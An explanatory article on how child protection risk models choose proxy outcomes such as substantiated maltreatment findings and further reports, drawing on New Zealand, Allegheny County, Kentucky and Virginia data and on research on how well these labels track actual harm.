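# Proxy outcomes in child protection risk models: substantiated maltreatment, re-referral and re-notification

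## Child protection records and what a model learns from them

Child protection agencies are public bodies that receive allegations of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them and, in a small share of cases, ask a court to remove a child from home. Since the 2010s, some agencies have given staff a statistical risk model to help them decide how to respond to a new allegation. The software calculates a score from information the agency already holds about the family and shows it to the worker making the decision.

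The score should track danger to the child, but agencies do not have a measure of that danger. They have records of what people told them and what their own staff then decided, so developers train the model to predict an event in those records. This event is the proxy outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label. It stands in for the target harm, which is the abuse or neglect the agency wants to prevent, whether or not anyone records it. A New Zealand model predicted a substantiated finding of maltreatment, while an early version of the Allegheny tool, in Pennsylvania, predicted a further report.

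### From a phone call to a court order

A child protection record begins when someone notices a possible problem, such as a teacher who sees a bruise or a nurse who thinks a baby is underweight. Harm that nobody notices leaves no entry. Some families are observed much more closely than others, which causes detection bias, a difference between groups in the chance that anyone will notice, report and record the same harm.

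Someone who notices possible abuse or neglect must then decide whether to report it. Most US states require people in certain occupations to report, while in Kentucky anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a child is abused or neglected must report it immediately, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). Teachers, medical staff, police and others with a legal duty to report make more than two thirds of all reports, according to Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024). At this stage the file holds a hotline worker's record of one person's suspicion.

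Agency staff next screen the report in or out, usually without having met the family. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), they generally screen out a report that contains no allegation of abuse or neglect, gives too little information to act on or belongs with another agency. The file then shows an allegation and a decision to close it, but nobody has checked whether the allegation was true.

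A report that staff screen in can follow one of two tracks. In the first, often called alternative response or family assessment, a worker reviews what the family needs and offers services without determining whether maltreatment occurred. In the second, an investigator gathers evidence and enters a finding. Substantiation is the official finding, under a legal or agency standard of evidence, that maltreatment occurred. Some states also use "indicated" for cases in which the evidence falls short of that standard but gives reason to suspect maltreatment or a risk of it. Child Trends points out that "unsubstantiated" may mean either that no maltreatment happened or that the investigator could not prove it. The Kentucky Legislature's *Title 922* regulations have a separate entry, "no finding", for an accepted report whose information turns out to be false or erroneous. A yes-or-no label built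 on substantiation codes both disproved and unproved reports as zero.

Removal requires further decisions, and a judge outside the agency makes the last one. In a review of removals, the Kentucky Legislature (2024) found that most of the 8,170 young people in out-of-home care in Kentucky in June 2024 were there because someone had reported alleged maltreatment, an investigation had found enough safety concerns to petition the court, and a judge had agreed. The record of a removal is therefore a court order and a placement date, and it reflects a judgment about where the child should live as well as about what happened to the child.

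Terms vary between countries, and sometimes between documents from the same country. An allegation made to the agency, here called a report, is called a referral in the United States and the United Kingdom and a notification in Australia and New Zealand. In US federal statistics, "report" means only a referral that staff have screened in, and a "victim" is a child with a substantiated or indicated finding. Some states say "founded" instead of "substantiated". England has no exact counterpart to substantiation; the nearest recorded event is a decision to place the child on a child protection plan.

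### How many reports get how far

US national counts come from *Child Maltreatment*, a report that the federal Children's Bureau compiles each year from data that states submit. The 2024 edition, published on 16 January 2026, covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2024. Child protection agencies received about 4.365 million referrals, or 59.3 per 1,000 children. They screened in 47.1% of these, or 2,058,720, for an investigation or alternative response, and determined that 532,228 children were victims.

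The first figures in that sequence count allegations and the last counts children. One allegation can concern several siblings, so dividing 532,228 by 4.365 million does not give the share of reports that investigators upheld. Child Welfare Monitor's tabulation of the federal data gives a more useful breakdown by child. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response, 15.8% had a substantiated or indicated finding, 56.2% had an unsubstantiated one, and 13.9% went through alternative response. Another 11.8% had no allegation made about them, a category that includes children drawn in because some states respond to every child in a family.

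The total number of referrals is itself an estimate, because a handful of states cannot supply the number they screened out and the Children's Bureau fills the gap using the rate in the other states. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives a lower figure of 4,087,496 for the same year, probably because it leaves out those estimates. By that count, agencies screened in just over half of referrals. Pennsylvania, where the Allegheny tool is used, sends less serious neglect concerns to a separate service whose cases do not enter the federal data. According to Child Welfare Monitor, that service received 176,496 reports in calendar year 2024, while child protective services received 41,070.

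Among victims in CWLA's figures, neglect accounts for 65.4% of maltreatment types, physical abuse for 15.7% and sexual abuse for 7.7%. Most cases involve caregivers, and *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (2026) notes that few involve abuse by strangers unless a caregiver was also neglectful. A model trained on findings of any type therefore mostly predicts recorded neglect by parents, even if the people who commissioned it were thinking of severe physical abuse of infants.

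Agencies have become more selective, screening in 57.6% of referrals in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog whose author thinks agencies are retreating too far from intervention, attributes much of the fall in recorded victims to policy, partly on the basis of the states' own commentary. Several states credit the drop in accepted referrals to centralized hotlines or new screening tools, and Nebraska reported a modest decline after it stopped requiring staff to accept every report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under. Vivrette (2026), in *Reports of Substantiated or Indicated Child Maltreatment in the United States Declined*, found that the number of substantiated or indicated reports fell again in 2023 although referrals had risen in both 2022 and 2023. Maltreatment may also have declined, but even if it had not, the rate of findings would differ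 between the 2017 records used to train a model and the 2024 records used to test it.

### Kentucky's screening threshold

Kentucky's legislature asked its staff in December 2025 to map how the state screens these allegations, and adopted the resulting report on 8 October 2026. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* describes acceptance criteria based on the child's age, whether staff can locate the child, whether the alleged perpetrator had a caretaking role, and whether the allegation fits a defined type of maltreatment. Staff also complete a standard questionnaire, the Structured Decision Making intake tool, which can screen a report out automatically or route it to a response other than an investigation. Otherwise, the tool generates a preliminary recommendation, followed by consultation before the final decision.

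In 2025 Kentucky investigated 58,778 reports (49%), turned away 33,827 (28%) because they did not meet the criteria, and marked another 27,695 (23%) as needing resources, according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), a local news account of the study. Staff apparently thought the families in the last group needed some kind of help. A data set with a single "screened out" flag would merge that group with the reports that did not meet the criteria.

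Virginia handled a similar volume of referrals very differently. Its agencies received 105,145 referrals in the year to June 2026, accepted 40,859, investigated 8,090 and entered 2,512 founded findings, according to All Virginia News' *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026 led to* (2026). Part of the contrast with Kentucky arises because Virginia generally sends accepted reports that it does not investigate to a family assessment. The gap in acceptance rates is narrower, at 39% against Kentucky's 49%. A Virginia family assessment ends without a founded or unfounded finding, so the roughly 92% of referrals that were not investigated could not give a model a founded label, whatever had happened to the child.

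Sources disagree on the number of reports in Kentucky. Downs and Barbee (2025), in *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools*, put it at nearly 55,000 for 2024–2025. Focal News, citing federal data, gives roughly 90,000 a year from 2019 to 2024. The Kentucky Legislature gives a figure that is typically more than 100,000 a year since 2018, and the 2025 figures above add up to about 120,000. The periods overlap, so growth cannot explain the whole spread; presumably the sources define a "report" differently. Anyone who trains a model on these records also has to choose a definition, and that choice affects the base rate of every outcome.

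The legislative study lists three common criticisms of Kentucky's intake: its screening criteria are narrower than the statute, it does not link repeated reports, and its neglect screening does not distinguish neglect from poverty. Failure to link reports would matter to a model that predicts further reports, because each unlinked report is a missing label. Earlier, in 2016, the state's external panel on child deaths and near-deaths wrote that screening out "may also serve to control workload", given caseloads and funding. If so, the same allegation could be screened in during a quiet month and screened out during a busy one.

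*Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (Ladd, 2026) reports that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die each year. Focal News counts 79 such cases among those the panel examined in 2024 and 63 in 2025. These numbers are small compared with the more than 61,000 reports that Kentucky did not investigate in 2025, and they do not show that an investigation would have prevented the deaths, but they do show that a screened-out report does not mean the child is safe.

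### From records to a score

To build a model, developers start with several years of past reports, all old enough for the follow-up period to have ended. For each report, they reconstruct what the agency knew on the day of the call. This information is broadly what the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* lists for the national case-level data: the type of maltreatment, the risk factors of the child and caregivers, the services provided and the outcome of the agency's response. Agencies can add their own records of earlier calls and placements. Developers then label each report 1 if the chosen event followed within the set period and 0 if it did not. The choice of data set limits what they can find. For example, the national child-level file for fiscal 2024 covers investigated reports, according to a notice on the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect's *Child-Maltreatment-Research-L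 (CMRL) List Serve*, so a model trained on it would have no examples of children whose reports an agency screened out.

Next comes the fitting. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the predicted risk for a case is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a fact about the case, such as the number of earlier reports, and each b is a weight. An algorithm searches for the weights that minimize the total, over all past cases, of

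−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. The penalty is large when the model gave a low risk to a case labelled 1 or a high risk to a case labelled 0. More elaborate methods replace the first formula and usually keep something like the second. In either case y is the only term that represents what became of the child, and its value comes from the agency's file.

Developers hold back some past reports to test the model. Once the model is in use, software computes p for each new report and often converts it to a simpler scale for the worker, such as 1 to 20. The table below shows invented test results for 1,000 held-back reports, grouped into three score bands.

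| Score band | Reports | Predicted risk | Outcome recorded | No outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 |
| Middle | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| High | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 860 |

A model is calibrated when its predicted risk matches the observed rate of the outcome among cases with the same score. This model is perfectly calibrated. In the low band, for example, it predicted a 5% risk, and 30 of the 600 cases (5%) had the outcome.

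Error rates require a cut-off. If the agency flags only the high band, there are 50 false positives (flagged cases in which the outcome did not follow), or 5.8% of the 860 cases without the outcome. There are 90 false negatives (unflagged cases in which the outcome did follow), or 64% of the 140 cases with the outcome. Flagging the middle band as well would cut the false negatives to 30 and raise the false positives to 290.

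AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 50%. The table yields 140 × 860 = 120,400 such pairs. The case with the outcome is in the higher band in 74,700 of them, and 34,000 are ties, which gives an AUC of 76%. Because AUC measures only ranking, halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though the model would then be badly calibrated.

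All of these figures compare the score with the recorded event, not with harm. Suppose every recorded outcome in the table reflects real maltreatment, but 60 more children in the low band also suffered maltreatment that nobody recorded. The true rate in that band is then 15%, three times the prediction. Measured against harm, the AUC is 62% rather than the published 76%, and the agency's flag misses 150 of 200 maltreated children. Suppose instead that the unrecorded maltreatment was among the high-band children, and affected 30 of those counted as false positives. The AUC against harm is then 82%, and only 20 of the 100 flags are false alarms. The agency's records, and therefore the published AUC, would be the same in both cases.

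## A substantiated finding as the predicted outcome

Substantiation looks like the natural outcome to predict, because somebody has already examined the allegation and decided that maltreatment occurred. New Zealand researchers chose it for what they believed was the first predictive risk model in child protection. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) described a prototype that used linked benefit and child protection records from the Ministry of Social Development. The plan was to score young children in families on benefits and offer preventive help to those with the highest scores. The main results also appeared in a journal article, *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013).

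### The New Zealand benefit model

The data covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families started a spell on a main welfare benefit between the pregnancy and the child's second birthday. A new spell began when a caregiver registered for a benefit or changed to another type, or when the agency learned that the child's caregivers had changed. The team scored each of the 103,397 spells rather than each child, so a child's score could rise if, for example, a new partner with a record of neglect joined the household.

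The label was 1 if a social worker substantiated any report of neglect or of physical, sexual or emotional abuse between the start of the spell and the child's fifth birthday. About 13.3% of the children met this definition. Emotional abuse was the most common finding, after 10.6% of spells, compared with 6.4% for neglect and 1.9% for physical or sexual abuse.

The team began with 224 candidate variables, most of them about the main caregiver or that person's partner. They cut these to 132 with a stepwise procedure, which repeatedly drops variables that add too little to the prediction. The model was a probit regression, which differs from logistic regression mainly in the curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The team fitted it on a random 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%.

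The AUC was 76%. When the team ranked children by their score at their first spell, 47.8% of those in the top tenth had a finding by age five, compared with 1.7% in the bottom tenth. Both percentages may slightly overstate how well the model predicts, because they come from the full sample, including the data used to set the weights. Children in the top two tenths made up about 5% of all New Zealand children in the cohort and 37% of those with a finding by age five.

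Offering a service to those top two tenths would have meant approaching about 3,284 children a year. Of these, 1,211 would have had a finding by age five and 2,073 would not. Vaithianathan and colleagues call the second group false positives, as is usual, but some of those children presumably suffered maltreatment that no social worker substantiated.

Performance also varied with the type of finding. Separate models had an AUC of 79% for neglect, 75% for emotional abuse and 68% for physical or sexual abuse. The top 20% of children on the general score included 54% of those with a neglect finding but only 39% of those with a finding of physical or sexual abuse. The overall AUC of 76% therefore gives little indication of how well the model could identify children at risk of physical or sexual abuse.

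The label also affected the estimate of benefit. The 2012 report assumed that the Nurse Family Partnership, a home-visiting programme, would reduce substantiated maltreatment in New Zealand by the same proportion as in an overseas study, where it cut the rate from 54% to 29%. On that assumption, offering the programme to the top two tenths would cost about NZ$48,000 per child spared a finding. The report's summary refers to a "maltreatment finding avoided", but its tables shorten this to "maltreatment avoided". The two are the same only if every child spared a finding is also spared harm and the programme prevents no unrecorded harm. Visiting nurses might also notice and report more maltreatment, so findings could rise while harm fell.

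### Scoring every newborn

The model could score only families on benefits, and its developers raised ethical concerns about applying it only to that group. The ministry therefore tested a model for all births, described in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) and in *Predictive modeling*, a journal article by Wilson, Tumen and Simmens (2015). The new model covered children who had a registered birth or appeared in a benefit claim by three months of age, an estimated 94% of newborns. It predicted whether a child would have any substantiated finding by age two, and the ministry then compared the scores of children born in 2007 with findings up to age five.

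The AUC was between 87% and 89%, depending on the birth cohort, up from 76%. Most of the increase came from the change in population. A national birth cohort contains many children at very low risk, whom a model can easily rank below the rest. When the ministry fitted a similar model only to children on benefits, the AUC was 74%. Yet 31.3% of the 3,000 highest-scoring children in that model had a finding by age five, against 30.7% in the all-births model. An agency comparing the two on AUC would think the all-births model much better, although they did about equally well among the families it would contact.

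Of the 3,114 children in the top 5% of scores, 30.5% had a finding by age five and the other 2,163 did not. The group included 31.6% of all children with findings. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, gives 31.6% as the share of the top group with a finding, apparently swapping the two figures, and describes accuracy as slightly lower than in the first model. However, the populations had different base rates, about 13% for the first model and 4.8% for the second. In the top tenth, findings were 3.6 times as common as the base rate in the first model and 5.3 times in the second. This ratio does not show which model is better either, because adding low-risk children to the population raises it.

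The ministry also trained a model on each of five labels, using outcomes by age two. It then looked at what had happened by age five to the 3,000 children with the highest scores.

| Label used for training | Children with it by age two | AUC | Top 3,000 with that outcome by age five | Top 3,000 with any substantiated finding by age five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any substantiated finding | 2.8% | 89% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
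| Notification | 8.0% | 86% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Investigation or family assessment | 5.5% | 87% | 48.1% | 30.7% |
| Finding other than emotional abuse | 1.1% | 90% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Physical abuse finding, or hospital admission for certain injuries | 0.1% | 79% | 3.9% | 28.7% |

The last column shows that about three in ten of the selected children went on to have a finding, whichever label the ministry used. The models probably relied on much the same information. Across 16 versions, the strongest predictors were other children in the family with recent child protection contact, the time the mother or main caregiver had spent on benefits, and a parent's own contact with child protection in childhood. Using a different agency record as the label might therefore have changed little about which families the agency approached, although similar percentages do not prove that the models selected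 the same children. The percentages also do not show that any of the labels tracks harm, since most of the labels come from the same agency's files.

The ministry acknowledged that nobody could assess the models' true accuracy, because much abuse and neglect goes undetected. It tested the alternative labels partly because some research suggested that reports might indicate harm better than substantiations do. A later study compared the New Zealand scores with injuries and deaths, but the figures above cover only outcomes recorded in child protection files.

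Some labels probably did not match even the agency's own findings. New Zealand had no single identity number across its agencies, so the ministry matched people by name, date of birth and similar details. It used strict matching to avoid attaching one person's history to another, but this meant that it missed some true matches. A child whose finding did not link to the birth record went into the training data as a 0.

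### Harm, evidence and the finding

Brett Drake, a social work researcher, had worked as an investigator in the late 1980s and had often felt more worried about some unsubstantiated cases than about some substantiated ones. Drake later proposed the harm and evidence model to explain why. As Cross, Fluke and colleagues (2010) set it out in *Rethinking child protective services substantiation*, a conference presentation, an investigator needs two things to substantiate a report: harm, or a risk of harm, serious enough to count as maltreatment, and sufficient evidence to show it. If H is the level of harm or risk, E is the strength of the evidence, and h and e are the thresholds, then

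finding = 1 if H ≥ h and E ≥ e; otherwise 0.

Besides disproved and unproved allegations, a 0 can therefore cover real harm or risk that fell below the threshold for maltreatment.

*Substantiation* (Drake, Fuller and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the model with three cases. In the first, a child has a bruise in the shape of the father's belt buckle and tells a credible story, and the father admits it. Both conditions clearly hold. In the second, a family with a history of neglect loses a second child, and the diagnosis is possible sudden infant death syndrome. If a parent caused that death, the harm was extreme, but the investigator may have no proof. In the third, an 11-year-old has repeated minor bruises that look consistent with abuse but gives an unclear and conflicting account, so two competent investigators could reach different findings.

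The consequence for prediction is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a finding into two parts:

P(finding) = P(H ≥ h) × P(E ≥ e, given that H ≥ h).

A model trained on substantiated findings estimates the chance that a child is harmed and that investigators can prove it. Suppose 20 of every 100 children in each of two groups suffer serious harm, but investigators can prove it for 16 in the first group and 8 in the second. A model perfectly calibrated to findings would give the first group twice the average risk of the second, even though children in both groups were equally likely to suffer harm. Anything that makes abuse easier to prove, such as a child being old enough to describe it, can end up with a positive weight.

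Cross and Casanueva (2009) tested Drake's model with the National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being, a US study that followed a representative sample of children investigated for maltreatment. Caseworkers rated the harm to each child and the sufficiency of the evidence, both "regardless of the outcome of the investigation". They rated the harm as moderate in 20% of cases and severe in 8%, and the evidence as probably or clearly sufficient in 38%. Investigators had substantiated 29.9% of the 4,515 cases in the analysis.

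The model predicted the actual finding in 85 of every 100 cases. Evidence was a stronger predictor than harm. In 9 of every 100 cases, the caseworker saw moderate or severe harm but the report was unsubstantiated. The evidence was insufficient in five of these nine, as the model would predict, but in the other four the caseworker thought it was sufficient.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well substantiation measures harm as caseworkers judged it. About 28 children in 100 had moderate or severe harm, and 19 of them had a substantiated report. About 11 other children had a substantiated report but mild harm or none. Substantiation therefore identified about two thirds of the children with moderate or severe harm, and more than a third of the substantiated children had mild harm or none. Some of those 11 were probably at high risk of harm, which can justify substantiation under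 Drake's definition, so counting them all as errors would be wrong.

However, the caseworkers who gave the ratings knew how the investigation had ended, which could have biased their ratings of harm and evidence towards the finding. An independent assessor might have agreed with the findings less often. Cross and Casanueva also found that, after they accounted for harm, risk and evidence, investigators were less likely to substantiate cases involving boys and more likely to substantiate those involving children aged 6 to 10.

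In a Canadian survey of 11,562 investigations opened in late 2003, substantiation was more likely when the report came from the police, even when the researchers controlled for the type and severity of maltreatment. The researchers suggest that workers may find police reports more credible. Uncooperative caregivers and housing problems also raised the odds of substantiation. Substantiation is still a noisy measure of harm rather than an arbitrary one, because the researchers concluded, according to Cross and colleagues, that consistent clinical factors such as physical or emotional harm mattered most.

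### Comparing children with and without a finding

Hussey and colleagues (2005) compared 806 children in LONGSCAN, a group of long-running US studies of maltreatment. They found no significant difference between children with substantiated reports and those with unsubstantiated ones on ten measures of behaviour and development, including trauma symptoms, socialization and daily living skills. In the national survey, the two groups also did not differ on standard measures of well-being, although caseworkers thought that children in substantiated cases needed more services. If substantiation separated harmed children from unharmed ones, the two groups should differ later.

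In these comparisons, both groups consist of reported children, and some in the unsubstantiated group suffered real harm. A small difference between the groups could mean that substantiation does a poor job of distinguishing maltreated children from others, or that maltreatment is only one of many hardships in these families and the tests cannot isolate its effect. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat the unsubstantiated group as healthy controls.

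Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, asked whether a substantiated finding predicts further contact with the agency. They used the same national survey as Cross and Casanueva, limiting their sample to 1,820 children who had no known earlier reports and stayed at home after the investigation. A further report followed for 15.3% of the substantiated cases and 18.0% of the unsubstantiated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Poverty was a better predictor, since families below the poverty line were about twice as likely to be reported again.

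The two groups look less alike on more serious outcomes. Of the substantiated cases, 8.1% had a later substantiated report and 5.3% had a later foster care placement, compared with 4.5% and 3.7% of the unsubstantiated cases. Neither difference was significant at the usual level, and the researchers acknowledged that the sample was probably too small to detect one. Kohl and colleagues concluded that agencies should stop using substantiation to decide who gets services. Their data support that advice better than they support the claim that the two groups carry the same risk, because later substantiated reports were nearly twice as common in the substantiated group.

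Fuller and Nieto (2009), in *Substantiation and Maltreatment Rereporting*, published in the same journal issue, found the opposite. They analysed 188,471 Illinois investigations from 1999 to 2004 using propensity-score matching, which estimates how likely each case was to be substantiated, given its known facts, and pairs substantiated cases with unsubstantiated ones that had a similar likelihood. Before matching, the two groups differed on most of the facts in the file, such as the number of allegations and who had made the report. Matching removed these differences, but the substantiated children were still significantly more likely to have a further report within 12 months.

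Sample size explains part of the disagreement, since a study of this size can detect a difference that a study of 1,820 children would miss. Services may explain more, because Fuller and Nieto left out cases that the agency had opened for family services or foster care, while Kohl and colleagues excluded only children who had left home. An earlier Missouri study by Drake and others found that services greatly reduced the risk of return among substantiated cases. If services go mainly to substantiated families and help them, they would hide a difference in underlying risk in the national survey but not in Illinois. Matching also balances only what is recorded in the file, and an investigator who has visited the home knows much more.

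The Missouri study, which followed about 60,000 children from the mid-1990s, also shows that the link between an earlier substantiated finding and a later outcome grew stronger as that outcome depended more on the agency. Cross and colleagues give the relative risks, meaning the rate among substantiated cases divided by the rate among unsubstantiated ones. For physical abuse, the relative risk was 1.17 for any further report, 1.92 for a substantiated one and 2.37 for placement in care. For neglect, the figures were 2.48, 2.88 and 3.58. The first finding may have marked the more dangerous families, and it may also have made staff readier to substantiate the next report and to remove the child. Neither the study nor a risk model trained on the same records could separate these explanations.

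### How the finding varies by place, year and response

Substantiation rates ranged from about a tenth to more than half across US states, with a national average of about a quarter, according to work that Drake and other researchers presented in 2010. Canada substantiated 49% of investigations in its 2003 survey, which excluded Quebec, and classed another 13% as "suspected". A developer who needs a yes-or-no label has to decide whether to count the suspected cases as substantiated. Legal standards also vary, from "reason to suspect" to "clear and convincing" evidence, although the presenters thought these differences had surprisingly little effect on practice. However, an analysis of state policies by Fluke and others found that the required level of evidence made a difference, as did the available categories of finding and the use of a central registry. It found no main effect for screening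 criteria or risk assessments.

Offices within one country can differ almost as much. Keddell reports that substantiation rates in New Zealand offices ranged from 16.2% of notifications in Timaru to 54.1% in Taumarunui. Of the reports that staff had marked for further action, the Canterbury region substantiated 26% in both 2010 and 2014, while Midlands substantiated 51% in 2010 and 50% in 2014. Keddell argues that the stability of these regional differences suggests they come from local thresholds and habits rather than from differences between cases.

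Local reporting practices could produce some of the gap, however. In Ōtara, the agency received notifications for 4.7% of children and substantiated 45.3% of those notifications. In Wairoa, it received notifications for 11.3% of children and substantiated 18%. The share of all children with a substantiated finding was almost identical, at 2.1% in Ōtara and 2.0% in Wairoa. Wairoa's staff may have been stricter about substantiating, or people there may have reported minor concerns much more often. For a model that scores all newborns, the relevant rate is the share of all children with a finding, which is much the same in both places.

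The all-births model did pick up local differences. One of the 13 variables it kept was the office that served a family's address, which Keddell places fourth. Keddell reasons that if an office's rate reflected real differences in need, the variable should have dropped out once the model accounted for other signs of need. That would follow if the other variables measured need well, but they were administrative records such as time on benefits and changes of address. The ministry had included the office to capture local deprivation and alcohol outlets as well as differences in staff decisions. Place helped predict the outcome, but we can't tell from this which of these factors was responsible. In use, though, the model would have given two otherwise identical babies different scores because of where they lived.

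Substantiation rates also change over time. New Zealand police began to notify child protection about every child present when they attended a family violence incident, and exposure to this violence came to count as psychological abuse. Findings of emotional abuse then rose. They levelled off after July 2010, when the agency started to log police referrals that needed no further action as "contact records" instead of notifications. Emotional abuse findings later fell from 7,992 in the nine months to March 2014 to 6,326 in the same period a year later, and neglect findings fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Notifications from outside the agency and findings of other types of abuse stayed stable. Keddell takes this as a sign that staff had changed their criteria for the most ambiguous categories, which seems the most likely explanation. Emotional abuse was also the largest part of the first model's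 label.

Alternative response, the assessment track that usually ends without a finding, also complicates the use of substantiation as an outcome. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 reports and substantiates 200. It then starts sending 400 of the less serious reports, which would have produced 20 findings, to family assessment. The agency now makes 180 findings from 600 investigations, so its substantiation rate rises from 20% to 30% even though the families are the same. If a developer drops the assessed families, the training data will contain more serious cases than the tool will be used on. If the developer codes them as 0 instead, the model will associate whatever puts a family on the assessment track with the child being safe.

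New Zealand avoided some of this problem, because social workers there could record a finding after a Child and Family Assessment as well as after an investigation. But they could also refer a family to a community service, which the agency called a partnered response, and a case that ended with that referral would add no finding to the label.

Access to services can also affect the finding. Eleven US states used substantiation to control access to services in 2010, which gave workers a reason to substantiate a borderline case if the family needed support. A US study cited by Keddell, Font and Maguire-Jack (2015), found that agencies were less likely to substantiate when they could offer services without a finding. Two families with the same problems could therefore receive different labels because only one lived near a family support programme that took unsubstantiated cases.

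### The dispute over the New Zealand label

Nobody in this dispute claims that substantiated findings capture all maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2013 that "only a fraction of all maltreated children are substantiated as victims". In their 2012 report, they acknowledged that a considerable amount of maltreatment stays hidden and that the model could not detect it. They defended the narrower claim that the model could rank children by the chance of a future finding well enough to help an agency decide where to offer voluntary services. They also compared its AUC with that of mammography for breast cancer.

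The main objection to using substantiation as the outcome is that it can depend on what a social worker can prove and on which services are available. A mammography study can check the scan against a later cancer diagnosis, which depends on neither. Gillingham (2015), in *Predictive Risk Modelling to Prevent Child Maltreatment and Other Adverse Outcomes*, argued that the nature of the data recorded about service users and services could make predictive risk models hard to develop. Keddell reports Gillingham's more specific point that agencies substantiate some cases for reasons outside even a broad definition of abuse, such as a child's behavioural problems or the lack of a caregiver. The New Zealand team had excluded findings of behavioural problems from its main label, which deals with part of this objection, but the exclusion would not catch such a case if a worker had recorded it as neglect.

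Keddell argues against using substantiation as the label, partly because it depends on the worker as well as the family. In one study where social workers read the same written case, their general attitudes for or against removing children predicted whether they would recommend substantiating it. The label also combines very different events. New Zealand received 146,657 notifications in 2014 and recorded 19,623 findings, of which only 5,912, or 30%, concerned physical or sexual abuse. Keddell expects risk factors for one type of abuse to cancel out those for another, leaving a model that relies on contact with government agencies.

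The 2012 results give this last argument mixed support. The developers found little to gain from separate models for each type of maltreatment, which suggests that mixing the types was not the main problem. The model for physical and sexual abuse was the weakest. That may mean the records contain little information about who will assault a child, whichever label the developers choose. But contact with government agencies did dominate the all-births model, as Keddell predicted.

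Earlier findings create a further problem, because the agency watches families it already knows. New Zealand's system alerted staff when a mother who had previously lost a child to care had a new baby. If staff then removed the baby at birth, they would normally record a new finding. A family with the same problems but no history would not trigger an alert. Earlier findings would therefore predict later ones, and the model would give them a large weight, part of which would reflect the alert system rather than the parents' behaviour. Past findings can also make a worker more cautious about a new report and so more likely to substantiate it. Ethnic differences in who gets reported also affect the label.

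The ministry's figures are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Among the 3,000 newborns with the highest scores, 60% had siblings or other children in the family with earlier child protection contact, compared with 35% of all children who had a finding by age two. In the high-scoring group, 92% had a parent or caregiver on benefits, compared with 79% of children with findings. Some of this difference would appear even if findings recorded maltreatment perfectly, because the strongest predictors are concentrated at the top of any ranking. But that concentration means errors in those predictors mainly affect families already known to the government.

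A later New Zealand paper, *Using family network data in child protection services*, counted either a substantiated finding or a serious intervention by the agency as the outcome. It also dropped one input, the number of earlier reports that staff had referred for investigation, to reduce the chance that one decision about a family would lead to another. Dropping that input may weaken the feedback, but an outcome that includes interventions depends even more on the agency's own decisions.

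Keddell objects mainly to scoring individuals and would prefer to use the data to direct services to areas with many children at risk, an approach that two of the model's reviewers also favoured. An error in one child's label does less damage when the agency is choosing between neighbourhoods, unless offices differ systematically in how readily they substantiate maltreatment. The office figures suggest that they do, so a map of risk by area would need to be corrected for those differences. By 2016, New Zealand had set aside the proposal to score children at birth because officials lacked "sufficient certainty" that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

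### Why Allegheny County needed another label

US developers have predicted substantiation mostly in research. Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, reviews several US studies that predicted substantiated maltreatment, including one with 78,394 cases and an AUC of 87%. None was designed for agency use. Tools intended for practice mainly predict placement or removal.

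Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, worked with some of the New Zealand researchers but could not simply reuse their label, because Pennsylvania has a separate service for less serious concerns. That service assesses what a family needs without deciding whether abuse occurred. Only investigations by child protective services can end in a finding of abuse, and child protective services received about 19% of reports statewide in 2024.

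If the label had been based on findings of abuse, about four in five reports could therefore never have been labelled 1. Such a label would also have excluded much of the neglect that the New Zealand model had predicted best. The first version of the Allegheny model instead predicted a further report or a placement, both of which could follow a report to either service.

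## A further report as the predicted outcome

A further report, also called a re-referral or re-notification, requires someone to notice a concern after the first report, contact the agency and give enough detail for staff to match the call to the same child. Staff must also log the call as a new report instead of adding it to the existing file. Nobody has to investigate or prove the concern. This makes a further report easier to obtain as a label than a substantiated finding, but also harder to interpret.

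A family may be reported again because a parent is still hurting or neglecting the child. It may also be reported because more people now have contact with it. For example, a family that accepts help after the first report may start to see a nurse or support worker who has a legal duty to report. Separated parents may report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute. In other families, the original problem, such as homelessness or a parent's depression, continues and someone notices it again, whether or not the child has been harmed.

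If H is harm during the follow-up period and R is a further report, then

P(R) = P(H) × P(R, given H) + P(no H) × P(R, given no H).

In Allegheny County, 53 of every 100 children whose reports the agency screened out had a further report within two years. Suppose 20 of every 100 suffered harm in that time, and people reported 15 of those 20 again. Then 38 of the 53 children with a further report suffered no harm. A model trained to predict further reports would mostly learn what distinguishes families that people report again.

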